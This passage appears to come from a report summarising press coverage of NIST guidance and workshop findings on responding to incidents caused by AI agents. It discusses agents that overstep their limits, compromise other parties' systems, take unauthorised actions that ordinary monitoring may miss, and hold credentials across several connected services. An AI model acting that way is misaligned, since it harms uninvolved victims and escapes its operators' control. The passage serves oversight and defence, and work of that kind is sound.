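- If one agent oversteps, the operator should stop it, pause similar agents and find out whether they were involved.
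- Before restarting, the operator should verify that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did.
- The operator should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but National Law Review notes that they can also apply to organisations that use agents. It predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, so customers could already ask suppliers which practices they follow.

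National Law Review overlooks some earlier work when it also calls the document the first government effort of its kind on agents. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that agencies from five countries had published guidance in the spring. The guidance listed risks from agents' behaviour and unclear accountability alongside the more familiar risks from excessive privileges.

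The TechRadar article argues that the NIST document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The document tells operators to notify the people affected, but this is voluntary, so victims can't rely on it. A company that has never used AI could still need to respond to an attack by someone else's agent. Its existing intrusion plans are the place to start, because it doesn't control the agent or the agent's logs.

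MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its main incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part on AI misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The plans follow a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports participants' concern that ordinary monitoring may miss unauthorised actions by agents, and that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. Someone may have to revoke all of the agent's credentials at once, which is much quicker if the inventory already lists them.
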